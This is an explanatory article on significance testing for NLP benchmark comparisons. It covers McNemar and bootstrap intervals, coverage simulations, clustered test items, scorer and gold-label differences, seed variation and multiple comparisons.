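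For every pair of methods with an average accuracy above 83.5%, the adjustment therefore makes the assumption least favourable to the claim. With 1,000 images, the estimated probability for accuracies of 90% and 88% would be about 9%. If both methods were right on the same 83% of the images, which was the upper quartile in the 12 tasks, it would be about 3%. When the weaker method's accuracy is below 67%, the adjustment instead assumes as much agreement as possible. The 86% figure could thus be too high or too low, depending on the accuracies in the papers.

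The typical claim is weak even without this assumption. A lead of 0.01 on 500 images is only five images. Under the same formula, the probability falls below 5% only if the two methods disagree on at most seven images (1.4% of the test set). Singh's compressed models disagreed with the originals on 12% of items in the median comparison, so two separately designed methods are unlikely to agree that closely. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a lead of 0.01 in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times larger than the median.

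Card and colleagues similarly assessed papers that reported improvements on GLUE, most of which had no significance test. They predicted the agreement for each comparison from a line fitted to the others, and estimated that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant. This is less pessimistic than the result for medical imaging, but many GLUE test sets have thousands of items.

### Recovering a paired test

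If the other system's outputs can be obtained on request, there is no need to assume anything about r. In research on predicting writers' native languages from their English, the lack of shared outputs had long discouraged significance testing. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) used McNemar's test to compare a new system with two earlier ones whose predictions were available.

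If the developers don't want to share everything, a researcher can ask for less. For accuracy, the published scores already give b − c, so McNemar's test needs only one more number, the count of items on which the systems disagree. The developers can work this out if the researcher sends them the outputs of the researcher's system. Benchmark organisers can also help. The organisers of SQuAD 2.0, for example, gave Card and colleagues the agreement rates between submitted systems. For F1, a paired bootstrap needs only the other system's numbers of correct and found phrases in each sentence, since the gold counts are the same for both systems.

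Another option is to rerun the rival system, if its developers have released it, but the new outputs may not reproduce the published score. Bestgen obtained outputs for five opinion-detection programs from a public software package, and some scored well below the figures in the original papers because the package did not use the best settings for each program. A paired test on such outputs compares the researcher's system with the rerun, which may perform worse than the published system.

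Papers often omit details needed for a faithful rerun. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that the paper on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, does not report the random seed, the evaluation date, or which program ran one of its models. The rerun must also use the same scoring method as the original. When Singh rescored the same model outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A rerun that slightly misses the published score can still provide an estimate of r to use with that score.

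For language-model evaluations, public archives increasingly hold item-level results, which show how each model did on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format and a community repository for evaluation results.

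With such data, researchers can test every claim on a leaderboard. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found only three significant differences in a one-sided paired test at the 5% level. In the median pair, the leading model was ahead by 0.17 standard errors.

Researchers should first check that both models answered the same questions. Singh found pairs of leaderboard runs with no items in common, which made a paired test impossible, and the published scores did not show this.

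Outputs are much harder to find for claims in individual papers and product announcements. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. The claims came from research papers, developers' model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. None of the sources released item-level outputs for the tasks behind the claim, though three released them for other tasks. Five reported too little even for a rough numerical assessment. The sample is small and covers only one kind of claim, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But these are claims of near-equal performance, where the overlap between the two models' errors matters most.

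The position paper that introduces OpenEval argues that developers produce item-level results when they test a system but routinely discard them after calculating the overall score. Releasing these results mostly requires converting and checking them, with no new runs. A more serious objection is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate their scores. The paper suggests delaying release or limiting access to verified users. For a paired test of accuracy, developers could also publish only each item's identifier and whether the system got it right, which would not reveal the questions or answers.

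## How accurate are the bootstrap bounds themselves?

The one-system bootstrap can mislead even when the rival's score is fixed, because the bounds may be too narrow or in the wrong place. If 95% bounds contain the true score on only 90% of test sets, a test at the 5% level has an error rate of 10%. Simulations show that this happens mainly when few test items affect F1 and when the items are not independent.

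### Percentile, basic, BCa and pseudo-count intervals

Tjong Kim Sang's bounds form a percentile interval, which runs from one percentile of the resampled scores to another.

The basic interval flips the percentile bounds around the observed score. In the five-sentence example, the lower bound of 46.2% was about 27 points below the observed score of 73.7%. If resampled scores can fall that far below the observed score, the observed score may itself be that far below the true one, so the basic interval puts its upper bound the same distance above the observed score. With S for the observed score and L and U for the lower and upper percentile bounds, the basic interval runs from 2S − U to 2S − L. In the example, it runs from 59.4% to 101.2%, so its upper bound is above the maximum possible F-score of 100%.

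Efron's BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) also uses percentiles of the resampled scores, but it adjusts which ones. The bias constant, z₀, comes from the share of resampled scores below the observed score. It is the point that has this share of a standard normal distribution below it, so it is zero when the share is half. The acceleration constant, a, allows for skewness. To estimate it, the computer leaves out one test item at a time and records d, the average of all these leave-one-out scores minus the score without that item. Then

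a = Σd³ / (6 × (Σd²)^1.5)

An ordinary 5% bound corresponds to the normal point z = −1.645, and a 95% bound to z = 1.645. BCa replaces z with

z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))

and uses the percentile that belongs to the new point. If z₀ and a are both zero, nothing changes.

In the five-sentence example, a is −0.018. Of the 3,125 possible resamples, 43% score below the observed 73.7% and 11% tie it. Counting half of the ties as below gives z₀ = −0.04, so BCa uses the 3.7% and 93.5% points, and both bounds move down. The treatment of ties matters a great deal on such a small test set. The formula in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) counts all ties as below, which puts the lower bound at the 6.7% point. The formula in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) counts none, which puts it at the 1.9% point. With thousands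 of sentences, ties are too rare to matter.

Anglin proposes a pseudo-count interval in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. Before resampling, the researcher adds four invented items to the test set, one for each cell of the confusion matrix: a correct item, a spurious one, a missed one and one correctly left out. Each resample then draws n + 4 items, where n is the original number of test items, and the researcher takes percentiles as usual. The invented items have an F1 of 50%, so they pull the score towards 50%. In a test set with 2,000 gold phrases, they would lower a score of 93.30 by 0.04 points.

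### Perfect scores and rare classes

If a system finds all 20 gold items in a test set, its recall is 100% in every resample. The percentile and basic intervals then have both endpoints at 100%, and BCa can do no better because its endpoints come from the same resampled scores. These intervals are too narrow, because a system with a true recall of 95% finds all 20 items on 36% of test sets, and one with a true recall of 86% does so on 5%.

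Anglin measured how often 95% percentile bootstrap intervals contained a true recall or precision of 95%. They did so 66% of the time with 20 relevant items and 38% of the time with ten. Nearly all the misses come from perfect scores, which should occur on 36% of test sets with 20 items and 60% of those with ten. When every item is correct, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval contains no other value. If all 20 items are correct, adding one success and one failure before resampling gives a more reasonable interval, from about 86% to 100%.

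Recall is calculated over the gold items, and precision over the found items. If 10% of the texts in a 200-text test set are positive, recall depends on only about 20 texts.

Rare classes also produce resamples in which the score is undefined. Suppose a test set has 30 items, three of them gold, and the system finds exactly those three. About 4.2% of resamples contain none of the three, so both precision and recall are 0/0. Anglin drops resamples without a positive case, while *RDMA* (2025), which evaluates a system for finding rare diseases in health records, sets undefined terms to zero. In the 30-item example, the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100% if the undefined resamples are dropped, but from 0% to 100% if they count as zero, because they make up more than 2.5% of the total. With Anglin's four invented items, only about 0.4% of resamples have no gold item, so this choice hardly affects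 the bounds.

Drawing separately from the positive and negative items, with both numbers fixed, also avoids empty resamples. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) does this for F1 in a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The method suits a test set for which researchers chose the number of patients in each group. In a random sample of texts, however, the number of gold items varies, so fixing it leaves out part of the uncertainty.

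Lam and colleagues used the language model BERT to find suggestions in 833 posts from a software forum. It found 77 of the 87 suggestions and wrongly marked 44 other posts as suggestions, for an F1 of 74.0. The delta method gives a standard error of 3.4 points if the number of suggestions can vary and 2.9 points if it is fixed, so fixing it would make the bounds about 15% too narrow for a random sample of posts.

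### How often the intervals contain the true F1

Anglin simulated F1 for a class that makes up 10% of the texts. The simulated classifiers had every combination of six levels of precision and six of recall, from 50% to 95%. For each combination, Anglin drew 1,000 test sets at each of many sizes from 30 to 500 texts and computed a 95% interval from 2,000 resamples of each test set.

With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage. With 100 to 300 texts, its coverage was still often below 95%. The pseudo-count interval had coverage at or near 95% in almost every condition.

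In Anglin's related simulations of simple proportions such as recall, when the percentile interval missed the true value, its lower bound was usually too high. This is the more harmful error when trying to show that a system beats a published score, because the interval may wrongly exclude that lower score. BCa had better coverage, but it was still unreliable below about 50 relevant items when the true value was 90%, and below about 75 when it was 95%. Adding two successes and two failures instead of one of each could overcorrect, making the upper bound too low.

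Lam and colleagues compared four interval formulas that need no resampling. The Wald interval is the observed F1 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the observed F1. The Wilson direct interval contains every F1 value within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error recomputed for each value. The Wilson indirect interval does the same for q = correct/v, then converts the results with F1 = 2q/(1 + q). The Clopper-Pearson interval also starts from q but uses exact binomial probabilities.

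The simulation used a million test sets for each of 18 conditions. This table shows the coverage of 95% intervals when half the items were positive and precision and recall were both 80%.

| Test items | Wald | Wilson direct | Wilson indirect | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
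| 500 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.7% |

With 25 items, 23% of the Wald intervals extended beyond the possible range of F1. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Lam and colleagues recommend the two Wilson intervals at every sample size, although the choice soon stops mattering as the sample grows. In the forum example, the Wald interval runs from 67.4 to 80.7 and the Wilson indirect interval from 66.9 to 80.1.

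Anglin's intervals were still unreliable with 100 texts or more, largely because the class was rarer than it is here. In the condition shown in the table, an average of 15 out of 25 items are in the class according to the gold labels, the system or both. At Anglin's 10% prevalence, with the same precision and recall, the average is only 12 out of 100.

André and colleagues used real classifiers instead of chosen probabilities. They fitted a smooth distribution to the outputs of each of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks. They treated each distribution as the population, so they knew the true score. They drew 10,000 test sets at each size from 10 to 250 images, computed the intervals, and counted how many contained the true score. For a few measures, they also tried test sets of up to 5,000 images. They did the same for image segmentation, for a total of 456 combinations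 of model and task.

The percentile interval was the most robust across measures, and the basic interval was nearly always the worst. BCa had better coverage than the percentile interval for F1 on small test sets, but its coverage for a median got worse as the sample grew. This is because leaving out one item often doesn't change the median, which makes the acceleration constant unreliable. For accuracy on ten images, typical coverage was about 91% for the percentile interval, 88% for BCa and close to 95% for Wilson's formula. André and colleagues warn against relying on BCa just because it is the default in the Python library SciPy.

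André and colleagues' preference for the percentile interval is compatible with Anglin's criticism of it. They did not test pseudo-counts, and the failures they found came mostly from rare classes. On test sets of 50 images, the percentile interval for accuracy had severe coverage failures only when the classes were unbalanced. The fitted distributions only approximate the real populations, although the results changed little when André and colleagues fitted them in other ways.

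Owen explains why BCa can be good in theory and poor in small samples. The error in each of BCa's bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, faster than for the percentile interval. But that rate applies to large samples, and in simulations with 2 to 20 observations, BCa intervals for a mean often had coverage far below the intended level. For a test set with thousands of names or phrases, all of these intervals will give almost the same bounds. With a few dozen relevant items, the pseudo-count interval is the bootstrap method with the best evidence for F1.

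### Micro-averaged and macro-averaged F1

With several classes, the total number of relevant items may be large while some classes have very few. How much this matters depends on how the score combines the classes.

Micro-averaged F1 adds up the correct, found and gold counts over all classes and computes one score from the totals. The overall scores in the 2003 name-finding competition are micro-averaged. If every item has exactly one label and all classes count, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy. Each wrong label is then a spurious item for one class and a missed item for another, so the found and gold totals both equal the number of items.

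A published macro-averaged F1 can't be compared with bounds for a micro-averaged F1, because the two scores can differ by several points for the same system. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a class with 20 items counts as much as one with 2,000. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) reports both scores for systems that find seven types of legal reference in documents of international law. The best system, Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in its prompt, had a micro-averaged F1 of 87.3 and a macro-averaged F1 of 80.6.

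Skura and colleagues' test set has 1,660 references, but two of the seven types have only 37 and 18. When they resampled the 434 test documents, the intervals for these rare types were 30 to 40 points wide. The two types make up 3% of the references, so they hardly affect the micro-averaged score, but they have two sevenths of the weight in the macro-averaged score. If each interval is 35 points wide and the two types' errors are unrelated, these types alone make the macro-averaged F1 uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction.

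André and colleagues found that macro-averaged measures needed larger test sets for reliable coverage. Accuracy, which is micro-averaged recall, reached about 94% coverage with 50 images, and macro-averaged recall needed three times as many. F1 showed the same pattern. Very rare classes can also disappear from resamples. One test set in the study has 823 images in six classes, one of which has only two images. About 14% of resamples would contain neither image, leaving recall for that class undefined.

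In *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) used the delta method to derive interval formulas for both averages. Lam and colleagues point out that Takahashi's group also found that such intervals have low coverage with fewer than 100 items.

### Dependent items and the design effect

All the simulations so far drew test items independently. Real test items often come in groups, such as sentences from one article or messages from one person. A classifier that handles a person's style poorly may get many of that person's messages wrong, so 30 messages from one person provide less information than 30 messages from 30 people.

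Statisticians call such groups clusters, and measure the similarity within them by the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

The intraclass correlation equals the correlation between two items from the same cluster. It is zero if items from the same cluster are no more alike than items from different clusters, and one if all items in a cluster have the same result.

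Suppose each cluster has m items, and each item's result has variance s². The variance of their sum consists of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of ICC × s². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

(s²/m) × (1 + ICC × (m − 1))

The factor on the right is the design effect. Clustering multiplies the variance by this factor and the standard error by its square root. With an ICC of 0.1 and ten items per cluster, the design effect is 1.9, and the correct bounds are 38% wider than those for independent items. For F1, an item's result is its contribution, 2 × correct − F1 × (found + gold).

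More texts per person increase the design effect, so researchers who can label a fixed number of texts should collect them from as many people as possible. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with an ICC of 0.1 and a recall of 90%, the 95% interval extends about 4 points on either side of the recall with 10 texts per person, and about 9 points with 50.

### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all the items in each one. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws clusters, but then draws items with replacement within each of them. Tjong Kim Sang used a cluster bootstrap when he resampled sentences, because each sentence is a cluster of phrases.

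Anglin tested both methods on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's chance of being right about a text averaged 90% across people, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an ICC of about 0.11. The test sets had between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. For each number of people, Anglin drew 1,000 test sets and used 1,000 resamples for each interval.

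Methods that ignored the clusters had low coverage. With 3 texts per person, the bootstrap that drew single texts had about 92% coverage, even with pseudo-counts. With 30 texts per person, coverage was only about 65% for the Agresti-Coull interval, a formula for proportions that also adds successes and failures.

The design effect predicts both figures, so this simple formula is a good guide to how much clustering reduces coverage. With 3 texts per person, the design effect is 1.2, so an interval that should extend 1.96 standard errors from the score extends only 1.77 true standard errors, which gives 92% coverage. With 30 texts per person, the design effect is 4.2 and the interval extends only 0.95 true standard errors, which gives 66% coverage.

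With 3 texts per person, the cluster and hierarchical bootstraps both had coverage of about 95% when Anglin added pseudo-counts in the form of an invented person. The cluster bootstrap gave narrower intervals, so Anglin recommends it for small clusters. With 30 texts per person, the two methods differed more. For 20 people, coverage with pseudo-counts was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one.

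The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it counts some variation twice. The differences between people's observed averages already include chance variation in their texts, and the second draw adds this variation again. In Anglin's population, this makes the standard error about 22% larger with 3 texts per person and 10% larger with 30. With 30 texts, the extra width happens to compensate for bootstrap intervals being too narrow when there are only 20 clusters. The hierarchical bootstrap's good coverage may therefore not carry over to data with a different ICC or number of clusters.

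A formula can make both corrections directly. Anglin divided the number of texts by the design effect to get an effective sample size, then reduced it further to allow for the small number of people. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage was 93.0% after the first correction and 94.7% after both. The formulas work for accuracy, precision and recall, but not for F1. For F1 in large clusters, Anglin recommends the hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts. The clustered simulations included only proportions, so this advice assumes that F1 behaves the same way.

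BCa is also harder to use with clusters, because its usual formula leaves out one item at a time. *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of systems that check medical claims, uses BCa for separate items and percentile intervals when it resamples whole source entries or claims.

### Choosing the resampling unit

Resampling imitates the collection of a new test set, so the unit resampled should match the way new data would arrive. If a classifier will be used on new people, the researcher should resample people. If it will only process texts from people already in the collection, differences between those people are not a source of sampling error, and resampling texts within each person is enough.

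Sometimes no resampling unit is fully satisfactory. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) evaluates a system that collects victims' names from news reports. One person can appear in many reports, and one report can name several people. Resampling people shows how the score depends on which names occur in the news, and resampling documents shows how it depends on the choice of news sources. The paper reports both and notes that neither people nor documents are independent. Resampling documents gave smaller standard errors, probably because there were more documents than people. Choosing the unit with the narrowest bounds would make the result look more certain than it is.

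Resampling whole clusters does not always make a large difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by 1,200 pairwise comparisons of their research proposals. The comparisons form 200 groups of six, and each group shares the same proposals. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, which corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

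The effect of clustering is also easy to exaggerate. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests search methods on 4,303 questions about 1,508 documents, and rightly resamples documents. But it states that resampling questions would make the effective sample size about three times too large, which would be true only if all questions about a document had the same result. With an ICC of 0.1 and 2.9 questions per document, the design effect is about 1.2, so the 4,303 questions are equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones.

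### A check on the 2003 name-finding data

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder resampled sentences and got bounds of ±0.7 points on F1 for the winning system on English in the 2003 competition. The formula for independent errors gives about ±0.5, so dependence between errors widens the bounds. Allowing for rounding, the design effect is between about 1.6 and 2.2.

Much of this could come from single mistakes that each produce both a spurious name and a missed one. The winner's precision and recall imply about 620 spurious names and 650 missed ones. If all of them came in such pairs, the design effect would be about 1.8. The rest could come from errors that cluster in difficult sentences.

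Resampling sentences accounts for both effects, but not for errors that recur across sentences. The 3,684 test sentences come from only 231 news articles, about 16 sentences per article. If the system mistakes a football club for a city in an article about the club, it may repeat the error every time the name appears, but sentence resampling treats errors in different sentences as unrelated.

The organisers did not resample articles, but the design effect shows how much the bounds could change. In this table, the ICC measures how similar the contributions are for sentences from the same article.

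| ICC within articles | Design effect | Bounds for the winning system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | ±0.7 |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | ±0.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | ±0.9 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | ±1.1 |

Even the widest of these bounds would exclude the third-placed system, which was 2.7 points behind. Closer comparisons are less certain. Bender and colleagues scored 0.97 points below Curran and Clark, just outside Curran and Clark's bounds of ±0.9. An ICC of 0.02 would widen those bounds to about ±1.0, and the difference would no longer be significant.

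Wider bounds for each system do not necessarily mean wider bounds for the difference between two systems. If both systems score lower on the same articles, resampling articles raises the correlation between their scores as well as the standard errors. The data files mark where each article begins, so a researcher can measure both effects from the public system outputs.

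## What can make a significant difference misleading?

Every resample in the one-system bootstrap uses the same outputs, gold labels and scoring program, so the bounds show only how the score depends on the choice of test items. A different scoring rule, wrong gold labels or a lucky training run can put a published score outside the bounds even when neither method is better. A larger test set makes this more likely, because it narrows the bounds without removing these other sources of difference.

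### Scoring programs

Two scoring programs can give different F-scores for the same outputs, for example because they handle invalid label sequences differently. If every name must start with the label B, an I should never directly follow an O, but some systems choose each label separately and occasionally produce this sequence. The scorer from the CoNLL competitions starts a new name at the stray I, while the scorer in NCRF++, a popular toolkit for training name finders, appears to ignore it.

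In *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, Lignos and Kamyab (2020) measured the effect on the English data from the 2003 competition. They trained 30 models with each of two labelling schemes and scored the outputs under both rules. On the test set, the NCRF++ scores averaged 0.52 points higher with one scheme and 0.58 points higher with the other.

Suppose a system labels only "Jones" in the name "Charity Jones", with an I. Under the CoNLL rule, "Jones" is a spurious name and "Charity Jones" is a missed one. If the scorer ignores the label, only the missed name counts as an error. The scorer then counts one fewer name in the system's output, so F1 goes up. At an F1 of 90 on this test set, ignoring about 60 spurious names out of some 5,600 adds half a point.

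An extra half point for the rival is more than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.4 points here. If the two systems are equally good and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, that half point raises the false-alarm rate of the one-system bootstrap from 10% to about 35%, and nearly all of the false alarms favour the rival.

The effect can be larger for languages with little training data. In *Addressing Barriers to Reproducible Named Entity Recognition Evaluation*, Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021) trained two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, ten times each to find names in African languages. In Kinyarwanda, XLM-R led by 2.37 points when they scored XLM-R by ignoring stray labels and mBERT by the CoNLL rule. When they swapped the rules, XLM-R trailed by 0.12 points. The swap changed whether the difference was significant in seven of nine languages.

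A researcher who has both systems' outputs can rescore them with one program. If only the rival's published score is available, the researcher can score their own outputs under both rules and see whether the conclusion changes. It also helps to know what kind of system the rival is. Many name finders end with a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses all the labels in a sentence together and rarely produces impossible sequences. For these systems, Lignos and Kamyab found that the two scorers differed by less than 0.02 points on average.

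### Gold labels

Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, searched the same English data for labelling mistakes. Using the outputs of the 16 competition systems and of models they had trained themselves, they looked for places where most models agreed with each other but not with the gold label. One person then checked the text and another reviewed the decision. They found 1,320 wrong labels among 35,089, including 421 of the 5,648 in the test set. For example, the gold labels mark Antwerp as an organisation in a passage about smuggling heroin to the city. A very good system, with an F1 of 93, makes about 400 errors on this test set, which is about as many as the gold labels contain.

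After correcting the labels, Reiss and colleagues rescored the 16 systems. All the scores fell, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. They state that the ranking did not change, but their own results show that some close systems changed places. Carreras and colleagues had entered two systems, and both lost ground:

| Comparison | Lead with original labels | Lead with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Florian over Chieu and Ng | 0.45 | 0.56 |
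| Zhang and Johnson over Carreras's better system | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Curran and Clark over Bender | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Carreras's weaker system over Bender | 0.38 | −0.20 |

Zhang and Johnson's bounds were ±0.9 points, so the correction would move their lead over Carreras's better system from inside the bounds to just outside them. Resampling the original test set could not have revealed this, because a wrong label stays wrong in every resample. Larger differences are safer. Florian's lead over Zhang and Johnson, for instance, fell only from 3.3 points to 3.0.

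The corrected data also create a second version of the benchmark. One recent name finder scored 93.22 when Reiss and colleagues trained and tested it on the original data, and 94.04 when they used the corrected data for both. A researcher who didn't notice which version a paper used could mistake this 0.8-point difference for progress.

### One trained system or a learning method

Ferrer and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a trained system that will not change and evaluating a method for producing systems. A company choosing between two trained systems needs to know which one is better. A research paper usually makes a claim about a method, such as that a new way of training produces better systems. Outputs from a single training run can support a claim about the system it produced, but they don't show how much another run would differ.

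*Using the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora* (Krymolowski, 2001) measured this variation for noun phrases. Krymolowski resampled the training sentences, retrained the system on each resample, and tested it on section 20 of the *Wall Street Journal* collection, Tjong Kim Sang's test set. The standard deviation of recall was 0.14 or 0.17 points for a memory-based learner, depending on the settings, and 0.93 points for SNoW, a network of simple classifiers. The 0.24 points that Tjong Kim Sang found for F1 by resampling test sentences is more than the memory-based learner's figures but less than SNoW's.

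Muñoz and colleagues also used SNoW to get their published score of 92.8. Tjong Kim Sang's score is 0.54 points higher, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.93 that Krymolowski found for SNoW. That figure may be too high for Muñoz and colleagues' system, because Krymolowski's version had lower recall and each training resample contained only about 63% of the distinct sentences. Still, a different sample of training text could easily have changed the difference by half a point, so the 2002 result is much better evidence about the two programs than about the methods they use.

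Neural networks vary even when the training data stay the same, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, retrained two name finders many times, changing only the seed:

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
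|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

Ma and Hovy reported a significant improvement over Lample and colleagues, but Lample and colleagues' system has the higher median score. When Reimers and Gurevych applied a randomization test to the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system, the p-value was below 0.01%, even after a correction for the number of seeds. The test correctly showed that one trained program was better than the other, but the same method had produced both.

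The standard deviation across seeds was 0.24 points for Ma and Hovy's system and 0.18 for the other, about half the sampling error of a score near 90 on this test set. Suppose two methods are equally good, each score has a sampling error of s, and r is 0.5. If the scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of t, the variance of the difference is s² + 2t², but the one-system bootstrap with 5% tails uses only s.

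| Training variation (t) | True standard error of the difference | Equal methods declared different |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s | 10% |
| 0.5s | 1.22s | 18% |
| s | 1.73s | 34% |
| 2s | 3.00s | 58% |

Recent measurements of t range from almost zero to far above the value in the last row. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) studied name finding on 61 datasets in 51 languages and found that changing the seed usually moved F1 by less than one point, as did resampling the test set. With all sources of variation combined, it concludes that differences below 3 to 4 points will not be significant on any single dataset. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation was roughly twice the sampling error, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 58%.

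In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which tests programs that detect reused passages in Latin texts, the score for ranking the right passage first varied about twice as much across seeds as across resamples, when both are measured as standard deviations. This figure is rough because it comes from only three seeds. The paper describes the two kinds of variation as comparable, but it compares the standard deviation across seeds with the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about two standard errors.

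The largest variation comes from training that sometimes fails. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of one language model on the same persuasion data averaged an F1 of 69.0, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. On another dataset, one run had an F1 of zero. Variation also depends heavily on the type of learner. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over 100 seeds in sentiment analysis. For less stable models on the same task, the variation across seeds was about ten times the variation across resamples.

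Reimers and Gurevych recommend comparing the distributions of scores over many seeds. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) considers this risky when only the seed varies. He argues that researchers should choose the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate, by trying several and keeping the one that works best on validation data. But for Lample and colleagues' system, validation scores predicted test scores poorly. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.23, and the run with the best validation score had a test score of 90.31, well below the median. Choosing the seed this way would hardly have reduced the variation here, though it may work for other systems.

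Ferrer and colleagues describe how to include training variation in an interval. The researcher trains several systems with different seeds, resamples the test set for each one, and pools all the scores. If the claim should also hold for other training data, the researcher must also resample the training set for each run. When only a published score is available for the rival, this method captures training variation only for the researcher's own system, because the rival's score comes from one run or an unknown number of them.

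### Other texts

Bounds from resampled newspaper sentences apply to similar newspaper sentences. Several groups have compared LAPOS and the Stanford tagger, two programs that label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, on different texts. Their comparisons can show how far a significant result on one kind of text extends to others.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, compared the Stanford tagger with LAPOS on the standard division of the *Wall Street Journal* collection into training and test sections. The Stanford tagger had an accuracy of 97.35% and LAPOS 97.22%, a significant difference by McNemar's test. When they divided the collection at random 20 times and retrained both taggers each time, the Stanford tagger was significantly better only once, and it was less accurate than LAPOS twice.

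Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the original result was overfitted to the standard division. However, they used a stricter threshold for the random divisions. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 20 tests lowered it from 5% to 0.25%. If the Stanford tagger's real advantage were about 1.3 standard errors, one would expect roughly one significant result in 20 divisions and two divisions where it did worse. The tagger may therefore be slightly better on this collection. On a re-annotated version of many of the same articles, it was never significantly better and was less accurate on 14 of 20 divisions.

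In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) compared the LAPOS and Stanford taggers on ten kinds of text, including emails, reviews and Twitter messages. LAPOS was significantly better on two, the Stanford tagger was significantly better on one, and the difference was not significant on the other seven. A researcher with only one test set could therefore have reached any of these three conclusions.

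A change of text can also reverse a much clearer result. Krymolowski tested his memory-based learner with a context of one word or three words on either side of a phrase. On the newspaper text, the longer context gave higher recall in every training resample. On 190 sentences from customers asking about flights, it did so in only 16% of the resamples. The longer context still gave higher recall at least 98% of the time on newspaper samples of about the same size, so the small number of sentences does not explain the reversal.

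Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, a reply to Gorman and Bedrick, that random divisions of one collection do not solve this problem. They measured tagging performance on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for no errors. On random divisions, a tagger scored 96.2 with a CRF layer and 95.2 without it. On news text from another agency, the tagger scored higher without the layer, 93.0 against 92.7, and this difference was significant. They recommend several independent test sets or, if there is only one collection, deliberately unbalanced divisions, such as testing on the longest sentences.

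*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a speech recognition study that favoured random splits, and attributes the disagreement largely to experiments that covered too few languages, datasets and model types.

Even a gap of a few months between training and test articles can affect scores. In the 2003 name-finding data, the training articles are from August 1996 and the test articles from December. When Reiss and colleagues divided the whole collection at random instead, their models scored about five points higher, which they attribute to the change in news topics between the two months.

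### Repeated comparisons and selected scores

Suppose a researcher compares one system with the published scores of 20 others, all exactly as good as it. At the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the test instead puts 5% in each tail, its intended error rate is 10%, so the expected number rises to two and the probability to 88%.

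The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same outputs. If the researcher's system happens to do well on this test set, it may seem better than several rivals at once. When r is 0.5 for every pair of systems, the expected number of false alarms is still two, but they tend to occur together, so the probability of at least one falls to about 66%.

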